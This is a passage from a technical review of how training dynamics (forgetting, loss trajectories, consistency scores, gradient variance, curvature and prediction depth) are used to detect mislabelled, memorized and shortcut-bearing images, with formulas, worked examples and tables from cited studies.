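*Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) uses an image's entire loss trajectory, whereas a forgetting time reduces that history to a single number. The paper compares the trajectory with those of probe sets, which are groups of 250 images of a known type. One set contains typical images and another contains atypical ones, both chosen by consistency score. Others contain images with random labels, images with noise added to the pixels, or pure noise with random labels. A further set contains images unlike those in the dataset.

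The method treats the losses after each epoch as coordinates and measures the ordinary straight-line distance between two trajectories. Suppose that over three epochs a typical probe has losses of 2.3, 0.4 and 0.1, a randomly labelled probe has 2.3, 2.5 and 1.8, and a new image has 2.2, 2.1 and 1.5. The new image is 2.2 away from the typical probe and 0.5 away from the randomly labelled one, so its history looks more like that of a labelling error. In practice the method finds the 20 nearest probe trajectories and lets them vote:

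$$p(m\mid s_i)=\frac{\text{number of the 20 nearest probes of type } m}{20}$$

where s_i is the trajectory of image i. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the method assigned 81.9% of held-out probe images to the correct set when it had to choose among the four sets with the most distinct curves. With six sets, accuracy fell to about 78%, because the extra sets had curves that overlapped with others. Random guessing would have scored 25% and 17%. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate two types of image with similar trajectories. It also has to give every image one of the types it has probes for, even if none of them fits.

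The method can work early in training. The order in which the network learned the probe sets was stable throughout. When the researchers used the trajectories to correct wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting after 10 epochs instead of 105 made little difference.

They also applied the method to the images that contradict a shortcut in Waterbirds and CelebA, such as water birds photographed on land. It found these images as well as or better than Just Train Twice, which collects the images that a first network misclassifies. For this task, though, the probes were validation images labeled with both the class and the shortcut, so a developer would already have to know what the shortcut is.

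### Agreement between seeds and architectures

Even with a correlation of 0.892 between seeds, the scores of individual images can change a lot. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 40 times and computed a range of difficulty scores, including average loss and forgetting counts. When they averaged each score over five runs and compared the resulting ranking with one from five other runs, the median image's position differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places (3% to 10% of the dataset), depending on the score. If a developer used the averages to divide the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images would change halves with the other five runs. Difficult images, which a developer would want to inspect, generally varied most.

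Combining several scores does not make the ranking much more stable. A single common factor explained about 85% of the variation among the scores, but a ranking based on it was about as unstable as one based on the average individual score. The scores also depended on the type of network. Those of eight carefully chosen images were usually enough to tell a ResNet from a VGG network, another convolutional design.

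These studies mostly trained networks from scratch. Developers now often fine-tune a network, taking one already trained on a large dataset and continuing to train it on their own data. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a DeiT-Small on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. DeiT-Small is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They fine-tuned each network ten times on the same training images and fitted a forgetting rate to each image's record.

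| Measure | Same network, new seed | Different network |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events, training from scratch (Toneva and colleagues) | 0.89 | no correlation reported |
| Second-split forgetting time (Maini and colleagues) | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Forgetting rate, retinal scans (Daga and Ramu) | 0.45 and 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Forgetting rate, birds (Daga and Ramu) | 0.44 and 0.37 | 0.19 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Daga and Ramu correlated the ranks of the images and the other two studies correlated the values themselves. In the fine-tuning runs, simple counts of forgetting events gave similar results to the fitted rates, with correlations between seeds of 0.37 to 0.56. Images differ in how easily a network forgets them, but one fine-tuning run gives only a rough idea of which images the network forgets most. Agreement was lower between the two networks than between seeds,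 even when Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) describes forgetting statistics as often highly consistent across architectures. That may be true of similar convolutional networks, but these measurements do not support it for a convolutional network and a transformer.

An earlier version of Daga and Ramu's study reported almost no agreement between seeds, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. It matched images by their position in the training set, but each seed split the data differently, so it was comparing different images. Matching by file name raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.53.

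The records also show that forgetting is usually brief. A network that had forgotten an image had a 47% to 70% chance of classifying it correctly at the next epoch, and fewer than 1% of images went from right to permanently wrong. A single forgetting event is therefore weak evidence about an image. Early loss was somewhat predictive of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.29 to 0.43 between an image's loss after five epochs in one run and its forgetting rate in another.

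### Images with a widely shared shortcut

These methods can find many mislabelled and atypical images, including ones that the network has to memorize in Feldman's sense. None of the experiments compared images that carry a widely shared shortcut with images that the network recognizes in the intended way, so we can only predict from the methods how the two would differ.

In the coloured-digit example, 99 in every hundred 3s are red and the other is green like the 7s. We would expect a network to learn a red 3 early and keep classifying it correctly, because the other red 3s support the same rule. The image would have few forgetting events, and its loss curve would resemble those of the typical probes. The network should not forget it during a second round of training either. In the linear model of Maini and colleagues, the term kμ²B has a plus sign for an example whose label agrees with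 the rest of its group, whether the group shares a colour or a shape. A red 3 should therefore have much the same record whether the network uses shape or colour. If anything, adding the colours should make more of the digits unforgettable, and the dataset would simply look easier.

The green 3 should look like a labelling error. The network would learn it late, and would forget it quickly in a second round of training because most of the green images in that round are 7s.

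Some evidence supports this prediction about exceptions. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the horses and airplanes in CIFAR-10, and the images it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. They infer that the network relied on the background. Toneva and colleagues' example of an unforgettable image, a plane in a clear sky, fits this inference. But this evidence is a selection of pictures rather than a count, and a person had to notice what the pictures had in common. In the Waterbirds and CelebA results, which also concern exceptions, the researchers supplied the labels.

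Research on difficult examples has had little reason to study easy ones. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) surveys methods for scoring difficulty, including forgetting counts and second-split forgetting, and presents a benchmark that compares 13 scoring methods. The benchmark's categories are mislabelled examples, outliers and atypical examples, and an easy image that carries a shortcut fits none of them.

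A developer who mistakes exceptions to the background rule for mislabeled images could make the problem worse. Maini and colleagues found that deleting the earliest-forgotten images improves accuracy when many labels are wrong. But if those images are correctly labeled planes on grass, deleting them removes the evidence against that rule, while accuracy on an ordinary test set might hardly change. The developer has to look at the images before deciding whether to delete them. This check doesn't help if every plane in the dataset has a blue background and every horse a green one, because the dataset then contains no exceptions.

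## Consistency scores and the variance of gradients

Forgetting counts and loss trajectories are measured on images that a network trains on. The consistency score, or C-score, measures how well networks do on an image they did not train on. A shortcut that the image shares with the rest of the dataset can raise its score, even though memorizing the image cannot.

### The consistency profile

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, start from the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training on n other examples:

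$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\big]$$

Here x is the image, y is its label, D is a random training set of size n, and f is the prediction of a network trained on D without this image. The values for all n form the consistency profile, and their average is the C-score. Suppose we measure the profiles of three pictures of trucks at three sizes:

| Image | 10% of the data | 50% | 90% | C-score |
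|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Truck from an unusual angle | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Truck with the label "ship" | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With more training data, the network is more likely to misclassify the third image, because it gets better at recognizing trucks. Jiang and colleagues saw this in real data, where networks trained on 90% of the dataset still misclassified the lowest-scoring images, sometimes more often than random guessing would. The researchers compare this to children who start saying "goed" once they have learned the regular past tense.

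For CIFAR-10, estimating the profile at every training-set size would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues used nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and tested each network on all the images it had not trained on. They trained 2,000 networks at each size for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet they had enough compute for only one size, and trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70% subsets. They later found that 500 to 600 networks in total give a fairly stable estimate.

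Close-up, centred pictures that look like many others in their class get the highest scores, while mislabelled or ambiguous pictures and unusual cases, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle, get the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the rankings from four convolutional network designs agreed well, with correlations above 0.91.

A high score depends on the other images in the dataset as much as on the image itself. When Jiang and colleagues cut the dataset to about 400 images from each band of scores, the network learned the low-scoring images faster because fewer images competed with them, and learned the high-scoring images more slowly because many of the images that had supported them were gone.

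### Learning speed as a substitute

Estimating C-scores takes hundreds of training runs, which is too many for most developers, so Jiang and colleagues looked for a proxy that needs less compute. Distances between images in pixel space correlated weakly at best with the C-score, with rank correlations between −0.10 and 0.15. Learning speed, measured as the network's average confidence in the correct label from the start of training to the current epoch, reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Forgetting counts did slightly worse and needed more epochs. When the researchers gave a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, learning speed identified over 95% of those images.

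This result connects training dynamics to generalization, because learning speed is measured on images in the training set, while an image's C-score comes from networks that never trained on it. If a network learned an image quickly by memorizing it, the two measures would disagree. Since they mostly agree, the images a network learns early are mostly those it could have classified correctly after training only on the others. But the C-score measures generalization to held-out images from the same dataset, where a shortcut still works.

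Kwok and colleagues point out that most difficulty scores correlate with one another, so a substitute has to correlate very highly with its target to be better than an unrelated score. Seed noise also distorts the comparison. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two scores on CIFAR-100, EL2N, which is the size of the prediction error early in training, and the amount by which the true class's probability fluctuates between epochs. The correlation across different seeds was 0.64, and correcting for noise raised it to 0.88. But when the textbook correction was applied to each class separately with only two seeds, it gave impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, for 70 of the 100 classes. Two scores from the same run also share its noise, which inflates their correlation. The correlation of 0.9 doesn't have this problem, because the C-scores came from other networks.

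### Agreement between parameter gradients

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a network learns consistent examples quickly because their gradients point in similar directions. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, had proposed this as an explanation of why networks generalize at all. Each training step follows the average of many examples' gradients. Directions that help many examples add up, and those that help only one are mostly lost in the average. If g_i is the gradient of example i with respect to the parameters and ḡ is the average over m examples, then

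$$\frac1m\sum_{i}\lVert g_i\rVert^2=\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_{i}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2$$

The last term is the variance across examples. For gradients of a given size, a lower variance means a larger average gradient, that is, higher coherence. The variance between random batches equals the variance across examples divided by the batch size, if the batches are small compared with the dataset.

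According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), coherence makes a model stable, so that it depends little on any single example, and stable models have a small gap between training loss and test loss. As some evidence for this, *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes optimizers that greatly reduced the gap, even when many labels were wrong, by suppressing directions supported by few examples. However, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) cites a study with more extensive measurements, which described the connection as "complicated". One likely reason is that a few difficult examples strongly influence the average once the network gets the ordinary ones right. Measuring coherence also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a separate gradient for every example. *Extreme Memorization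 via Scale of Initialization* (2020) therefore also compares the network's internal representations of the examples, which training computes anyway.

High coherence shows only that many examples share a feature, which may be a shortcut or a core feature. In the linear model with two features, every ordinary example has the gradient −e(3, 1), so agreement is perfect even though the shortcut supplies nine tenths of the output. For an exception, where the shortcut has the wrong sign, the gradient at the start of training is −(−3, 1). Its dot product with an ordinary example's gradient is −9 + 1 = −8, so a small gradient step on one raises the loss on the other. Low agreement can therefore reveal exceptions.

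### The variance of gradients

In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020), the variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much the gradients with respect to one image's input pixels vary over training. Despite the similar name, it differs from the variance of parameter gradients across images at one point in training. The computation has five steps.

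1. At one checkpoint, find how much the score of the image's true class would change if each pixel changed slightly. The score is the network's output before it is turned into a probability.
2. Average over the colour channels, which leaves one number per pixel.
3. Repeat this at K checkpoints, giving the maps S_1 to S_K.
4. For each pixel, measure how much the K values vary around their mean μ:

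$$\operatorname{VoG}_p=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_t-\mu)^2$$

5. Average over all pixels, then subtract the mean score of the image's class and divide by the class's standard deviation.

An ordinary variance would divide by K rather than √K, but the difference scales every image's score by the same factor. If a pixel's gradient is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at three checkpoints, the result is about 0.01. If the gradient is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4, the result is about 0.50, because the network's use of that pixel has changed much more.

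Agarwal and colleagues first tested VoG on a small network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The points closest to the boundary between the classes had the highest scores. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and computed VoG separately for the first three epochs and the last three. Late in training, images with high scores had the highest error rates. Early in training, the relation reversed, apparently because the network was still changing most on the easy images. On the CIFAR datasets, the reversal appeared only when the researchers lowered the early learning rate. A developer who reads a high score as a sign of difficulty could therefore be wrong early in a run, when a warning would be most useful.

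The most suggestive result for shortcuts concerns the apples in CIFAR-100. Early in training, red apples were over-represented among the images with the lowest scores, and Agarwal and colleagues infer that the network had a colour bias. Late in training, the low-scoring apples had uncluttered backgrounds instead. The evidence for a colour bias depends on a person looking at the 25 lowest-scoring images and noticing the red apples. The inference also fits poorly with the reversal, because easy images had high scores early on, and a network that relies on redness should find red apples easy. Redness is also not clearly a shortcut, since many apples are red.

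To test memorization, the researchers shuffled 20% of the labels and trained until the network fitted every image.

| Dataset | Mean VoG, correct labels | Mean VoG, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 (standard deviation 0.54) | 0.85 (0.75) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.71) |

The differences are statistically significant, but with 50,000 images even a small difference would be. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, a random image with a shuffled label scores higher than a random correctly labeled one only about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. VoG therefore detects memorization on average but does not reliably identify individual memorized images.

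VoG has practical advantages. It needs only three checkpoints from one run, and it still gives a useful ranking when the predicted label replaces the true one. Agarwal and colleagues found that an image's score varied very little across ten seeds. However, VoG was among the scores whose rankings Kwok and colleagues found unstable between runs, because images next to each other in the ranking have very similar scores.

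The results are weaker for text. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model BERT to detect sexist posts and computed gradients with respect to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. VoG scores did not clearly separate the sexist posts that were classified correctly from those that were misclassified. Removing 5% to 30% of the posts by VoG was no better than removing posts at random.

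### Curvature as a cheaper measure of memorization

Another measure based on input gradients has a closer connection to memorization. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how sharply the loss bends around an image. They change every pixel by a tiny amount h, up or down at random, and record how much the loss gradient changes:

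$$\operatorname{Curv}(x)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert\nabla_x L_t(x+hv_i)-\nabla_x L_t(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Each v_i is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, n is the number of patterns (ten in their experiments), and T is the number of epochs. Intuitively, a network that has memorized an exception has to bend its decision boundary around that one image, so the loss changes quickly nearby.

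Calculating curvature takes only one training run, while Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks for their memorization scores. The cosine similarity between the two measures was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine similarity. It would be about 0.75 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, though it is lower for lists with a few large values, as here. Tests with wrong labels give clearer evidence. When Garg and colleagues changed 1% of the labels, curvature ranked a random mislabelled image above a random correct one 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. With 10% changed, the figures were 92.9% and 84.3%, about the same as for Confident Learning, an established method for finding labelling errors. Curvature also revealed identical pictures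 with different labels, which the memorization scores had missed. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to such pairs.

On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell as it became more confident, while the curvature of held-out images kept rising. Garg and colleagues therefore average curvature over the whole run, which makes the score more reliable but means it is only available when training ends.

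Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved an upper bound on Feldman's score:

$$\lvert\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)\rvert\le\frac1L\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Curv}(z_i,S^{\setminus i})\big]+c_1$$

Here L is the largest possible loss, z_i is the example, and the curvature is that of a network trained without z_i. The constant c_1 is the same for every example, but some of its terms grow with the size of the dataset, so the bound can easily exceed 1, the highest possible memorization score. The bound is more useful for its prediction that memorization rises roughly linearly with curvature, as it did in experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. High curvature still does not prove memorization, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on memorization.

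In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, curvature is better at detecting that a model is memorizing than at identifying which images it copies. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on small sets of portraits and photographs and counted how often they reproduced a training image. On the portraits, the average curvatures of training and held-out images were similar at first and separated when copying began to accelerate. On the photographs, the held-out loss kept falling while the models memorized, so it was not a useful warning sign. A developer can monitor the gap between the average curvatures during training without generating any images. But once a model was copying heavily, the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

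### Why a shared shortcut raises the score

Held-out images usually carry the same shortcut as the training images. A smudged 3 that networks recognize by shape only half the time would have a C-score of about 0.5. If it is red, like nearly all the other 3s, a network trained on those 3s will classify it correctly almost every time, even with a small training set, so its score rises to nearly 1. If the 7s are green, a green 3 gets a score near 0, however clearly it is written, because networks that rely on colour will classify it as a 7.

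Jiang and colleagues make a similar point without discussing shortcuts. A photograph of a red lake and a purple forest would normally be an outlier, but it could be highly regular for a model that uses only brightness. The score measures regularity in terms of the features the network uses. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the shortcut labels became easier to learn as they correlated more strongly with the true labels, so we expect the most reliable shortcuts to raise the score the most.

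The most direct test used related scores instead of the C-score itself. Fazla and Hashemi computed EL2N on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and the scores changed considerably. A picture of a common-looking bird could rank as harder than one of an unusual bird simply because of what was behind it. They also trained new networks on 10% of each of four datasets with known shortcuts, choosing the images in different ways. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and shortcut:

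| Images chosen | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest EL2N (easiest) | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| At random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Highest EL2N (hardest) | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Equal numbers from each combination | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |

The easiest images gave worse results than random ones on all four datasets, as we would expect if most of them follow the shortcut. The hardest images helped a lot on the first two datasets but hurt on the other two, so a high score does not reliably indicate an exception. The last row needs a shortcut label for every image, so *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) treats this kind of selection as an upper bound.

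### Scoring again without the shortcut

A developer who suspects colour can remove its connection to the label by giving every digit a random colour. There are then two ways to repeat the scoring, and they answer different questions. Suppose the original networks use nothing but colour:

| Image | Original score | New networks, random colours in training and testing | Original networks, random colours in testing only |
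|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Smudged red 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Clear green 3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Training new networks shows how hard each image is to recognize by shape. The smudged 3 was always difficult, and the green 3 was easy. But the clear red 3 has nearly the same score as before, even though the original networks did not use its shape at all. Testing the original networks on recoloured images reveals their dependence on colour for all three digits.

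Both methods require the developer to know which feature to remove and how to remove it without damaging the rest of the image. This is easy in Waterbirds, where researchers artificially combined the birds and backgrounds. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses a simple version of the second method. It compares a model's performance on recordings with and without a particular sound, keeping the recordings of the other classes identical, and counts the shortcut as learned if performance is significantly better with the sound. If a developer can build such a test set, the only thing they learn from also scoring every image is which images the shortcut affects.

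Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the two scores without knowing the shortcut. They train a first network that gives extra weight to the images with the lowest loss, which pushes it further towards whatever it learns first. They then train a second network on top of the first one's predictions, so that it gains little by learning the same feature again. Each image gets two difficulty scores, one from its average loss in each network. On Waterbirds, the researchers compared the second score with that of a network trained only on cut-out birds. For the 100 images whose birds the method rated hardest, the cosine similarity was 0.918. Choosing training images by the two scores raised worst-group accuracy to 91.9% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on coloured digits, without shortcut labels.

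The method assumes that the network learns the unwanted feature first, so the renaming argument applies here too. The developer no longer has to name the shortcut or cut it out of the images, but still has to know that it is easier to learn than the core feature.

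## Image experiments with planted shortcuts

If a network learns some images in an ordinary dataset unusually fast, researchers can't be sure that a shortcut is the cause. They therefore plant a shortcut themselves, for example by adding a white square to every image of one class, so that they know what the shortcut is, which images contain it and how reliably it predicts the label. They can also train a second network on the same images without the square and compare the two runs. Removing the square from the test images shows whether the first network depended on it.

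Planted shortcuts tend to be simple and conspicuous, so a method that finds them may still miss natural ones. The renaming argument also applies, because the curves can't show which feature the designer wanted. But these experiments can show how often unwanted features look different from wanted ones in practice. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and later work has qualified some of their conclusions.

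### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, looked for shortcuts in a deep network's early layers, which are the first to process an image. They hypothesized that a harmful shortcut would show up there soon after training starts, based on three premises: a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, early layers tend to learn the easy features, and networks learn easy features sooner.

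To measure this, they used prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues had introduced in 2021. It is roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer on an image is settled. The researchers first run a sample of training images through the network and save the output of every layer. They then run the image of interest through the network and, at each layer, find the 29 training images with the most similar outputs. Those 29 images vote on the label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer whose vote agrees with the votes at all later layers:

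$$\operatorname{PD}(x)=\min\{\,k : f_k(x)=f_i(x)\ \text{ for all } i>k\,\}$$

where f_k(x) is the result of the vote at layer k. If the votes in a six-layer network are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, the depth is 4.

In a partly trained network, the vote may be close to a tie. For tasks with two classes, Murali and colleagues treat the depth as undefined if each class gets between 40% and 60% of the vote at any of the last three layers. Varying the number of neighbours between 5 and 30 made little difference. A developer can compute the depths at any checkpoint and plot them as a histogram without knowing what the shortcut is.

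### Two pictures in one image

In the first experiment, each input consisted of two pictures, with the core feature below and the shortcut above. Both matched the label in every training image. In one version, a coat or a dress appeared below a handwritten 0 or 1. Murali and colleagues also measured the average prediction depth of each kind of picture on its own. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the upper picture and measured the remaining accuracy, where 50% is chance.

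| Core feature (mean depth) | Shortcut (mean depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
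| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was above 98.9% in all six cases, so this usual measure did not distinguish them. The network relied on whichever picture was easier. Murali and colleagues conclude that a shortcut harder than the core feature is benign, although a designer who wanted to classify the photographs would presumably have considered the first run a failure.

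The last row is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The two features have similar depths in that row, and which one the network used varied with the random seed. Prediction depth is therefore a good guide to feature use only when the gap in difficulty is large.

As with the stars and moons, the type of network matters. A fully connected network can learn that a white patch is in one corner for even digits and in another for odd ones, but a network cannot learn this if it processes small regions separately and pools the results without regard to position.

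### Early peaks in X-ray classifiers

Murali and colleagues then looked at the depths during training on datasets with a known shortcut. They added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, in a different location for each of the ten classes. The network trained with the patches had a mean depth of 1.06 and classified about 8% of unaltered characters correctly. A network trained without them had a mean depth of 5.25 and classified about 98% correctly.

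Two X-ray datasets had a less artificial shortcut. In one, the COVID-19 cases and the negative cases came from different collections. In the other, most of the pneumonia cases came from a different collection than most of the healthy cases. A network could therefore learn to recognize the source. The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, and found a very high peak in the histogram at layers 1 to 4. Grad-CAM heat maps, which show the image regions that most affect the output, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

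The third X-ray dataset had a naturally occurring shortcut, the chest drains used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain in the image is a good sign that the patient has the condition, but a classifier that relies on drains is of little use for patients who have not yet been treated. The histogram was less lopsided than in the other two datasets but still had peaks at early layers, and the heat maps for those layers highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. The network ranked a random diseased patient above a random healthy one with probability 0.94 when the diseased patient had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

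On the chest drain dataset, the early peaks at layers 4 and 40 were present after one epoch and hardly changed afterwards, while a peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. On the other datasets, the early peak was visible by the second epoch. The chest drain network's accuracy and ranking performance curves showed normal improvement, so a developer who monitored only those curves would have had no such warning.

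An early peak suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. Because radiologists find these diagnoses difficult, Murali and colleagues were suspicious of the X-ray classifiers, but they still had to inspect the heat maps and judge that a drain is not a symptom. The variance of gradients had a similar limitation, since a person had to notice that the apples with low scores early in training were red.

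The best control in the paper uses photographs of cows and birds. In 90% of the training images, cows stood on grass and birds were on water. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% training accuracy but only 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed, and the histogram of depths had a peak at the first layer. When every combination of animal and background was equally common, the depths shifted towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. The animals were the same in both datasets, so the shift is fairly good evidence that the early peak came from the background. A developer with only the first dataset could not make this comparison.

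### Later work on depth

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a follow-up by Boland and colleagues that turned the histogram into a statistical test. They trained one network on images with a planted shortcut, such as a small red square, and another on images without it. They then ran both on a test set where the shortcut was equally common in both classes and checked whether their mean depths differed significantly. The method needs a dataset without the shortcut for comparison, but a developer who has one could train on it instead. Boland and colleagues tested only artificial shortcuts.

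A more serious qualification came from Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage that a shortcut does. Let E(a, b) be the error rate on clean test images when the lower layers train on data a and the upper layers on data b, where s means data with the shortcut and c means clean data. The total damage can be split in two ways:

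$$\begin{aligned}E(s,s)-E(c,c)&=[E(s,s)-E(c,s)]+[E(c,s)-E(c,c)]\\&=[E(s,s)-E(s,c)]+[E(s,c)-E(c,c)]\end{aligned}$$

The first term in the top line measures how much the lower layers encode the shortcut. The last term in the bottom line measures how much of the core feature they have lost, since training the upper layers on clean data cannot repair that loss. Suppose the error is 10% when all layers train on clean data, 50% when all layers train with the shortcut, and 25% when only the lower layers do. The lower layers' loss of the core feature then accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points that the shortcut adds to the error.

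Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of network into six blocks each and fine-tuned them on Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with a digit as a watermark. No single block accounted for all the damage. Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, which agrees with Murali and colleagues, but later blocks contributed by losing core features. The pattern varied a lot between datasets and networks. An early peak can therefore show only part of the damage, and no single layer is the right one to monitor in every network.

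### What happens to the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed both the easier and the harder feature through training, whereas Murali and colleagues treated the easier feature as the one the network learns. Qiu, Kuang and Goel used artificial data so they could set each feature's difficulty. In one version, the label is the product of ten numbers that are each +1 or −1, and the shortcut is the product of four others. Such a product is called a parity and gets harder to learn as the number of factors grows. The XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is essentially a parity of two numbers.

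Let p be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Qiu and colleagues found that a shortcut slows learning of the core feature, even when the shortcut is nearly as complex as the core feature. They explain the slowdown by supposing that part of the network has already learned the shortcut and gives the matching label a probability of p. The error is then 1 − p on an ordinary example and p on an exception. Ordinary examples make up a share p of the data, so the average error available for learning the core feature is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p. Without any correlation, it would be one half. The ratio is

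$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2}=4p(1-p)$$

The core feature's gradient therefore shrinks to 36% of its normal size when the shortcut is right 90% of the time, and to about 4% when it is right 99% of the time. This calculation applies only while the rest of the network has learned almost nothing. In the experiments, the delay in learning the core feature was small until the shortcut's accuracy passed a threshold, then grew sharply. With unlimited fresh data, the network learned the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, but with a limited dataset it often ended up less accurate.

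Qiu and colleagues also report that separate groups of neurons, which they call subnetworks, learn the two features. In the artificial tasks, they saw this in the weights of individual neurons. Almost all the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept it, while others gradually learned the core feature. For images, they retrained the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and counted the neurons with large weights each time. On Waterbirds they found 135 core neurons and 72 shortcut neurons, with 6 in both groups. On a dataset of paired pictures they found 86 core neurons and 81 shortcut neurons, with 5 in both.

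The overlaps observed in the image experiments do not show that training keeps the features apart, because they are no smaller than chance would produce. The final layer of the ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, and two groups of the same sizes picked at random would overlap by about 5 neurons on Waterbirds and 3 on the paired pictures.

### Shortcuts that remain in the network

A network can learn the core feature and still keep the shortcut. After p = 0.9 in training, Qiu and colleagues could still read the shortcut from the network's last layer long after it had learned the core feature. At p = 0.6, the shortcut faded. Their formula for the loss explains the difference. If the core part of the network contributes a margin of γ_c and the shortcut part contributes γ_s, the loss is proportional to

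$$-p\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-p)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),\qquad \phi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With p = 0.9, the best value of γ_s is about 2.2 when the core part contributes nothing and about 1.1 when γ_c is 5. At γ_c = 5, the network classifies the exceptions correctly, because 5 − 1.1 is positive, but keeping the shortcut still lowers the loss a little. With p = 0.6 and γ_c = 5, the best value of γ_s is only about 0.2.

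This is a problem for any detector that looks for the shortcut inside the network, because the detector could keep raising an alarm after the shortcut has stopped causing mistakes. The last layer's weights partly determine whether the network depends on the shortcut. In the parity task, the core neurons had 1.58 times as much weight in the last layer as the shortcut neurons. Retraining only that layer on balanced data raised the ratio to 57. Balancing the data requires knowing what the shortcut is, so a developer can use this remedy only after finding the shortcut.

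### Debiasing by early errors

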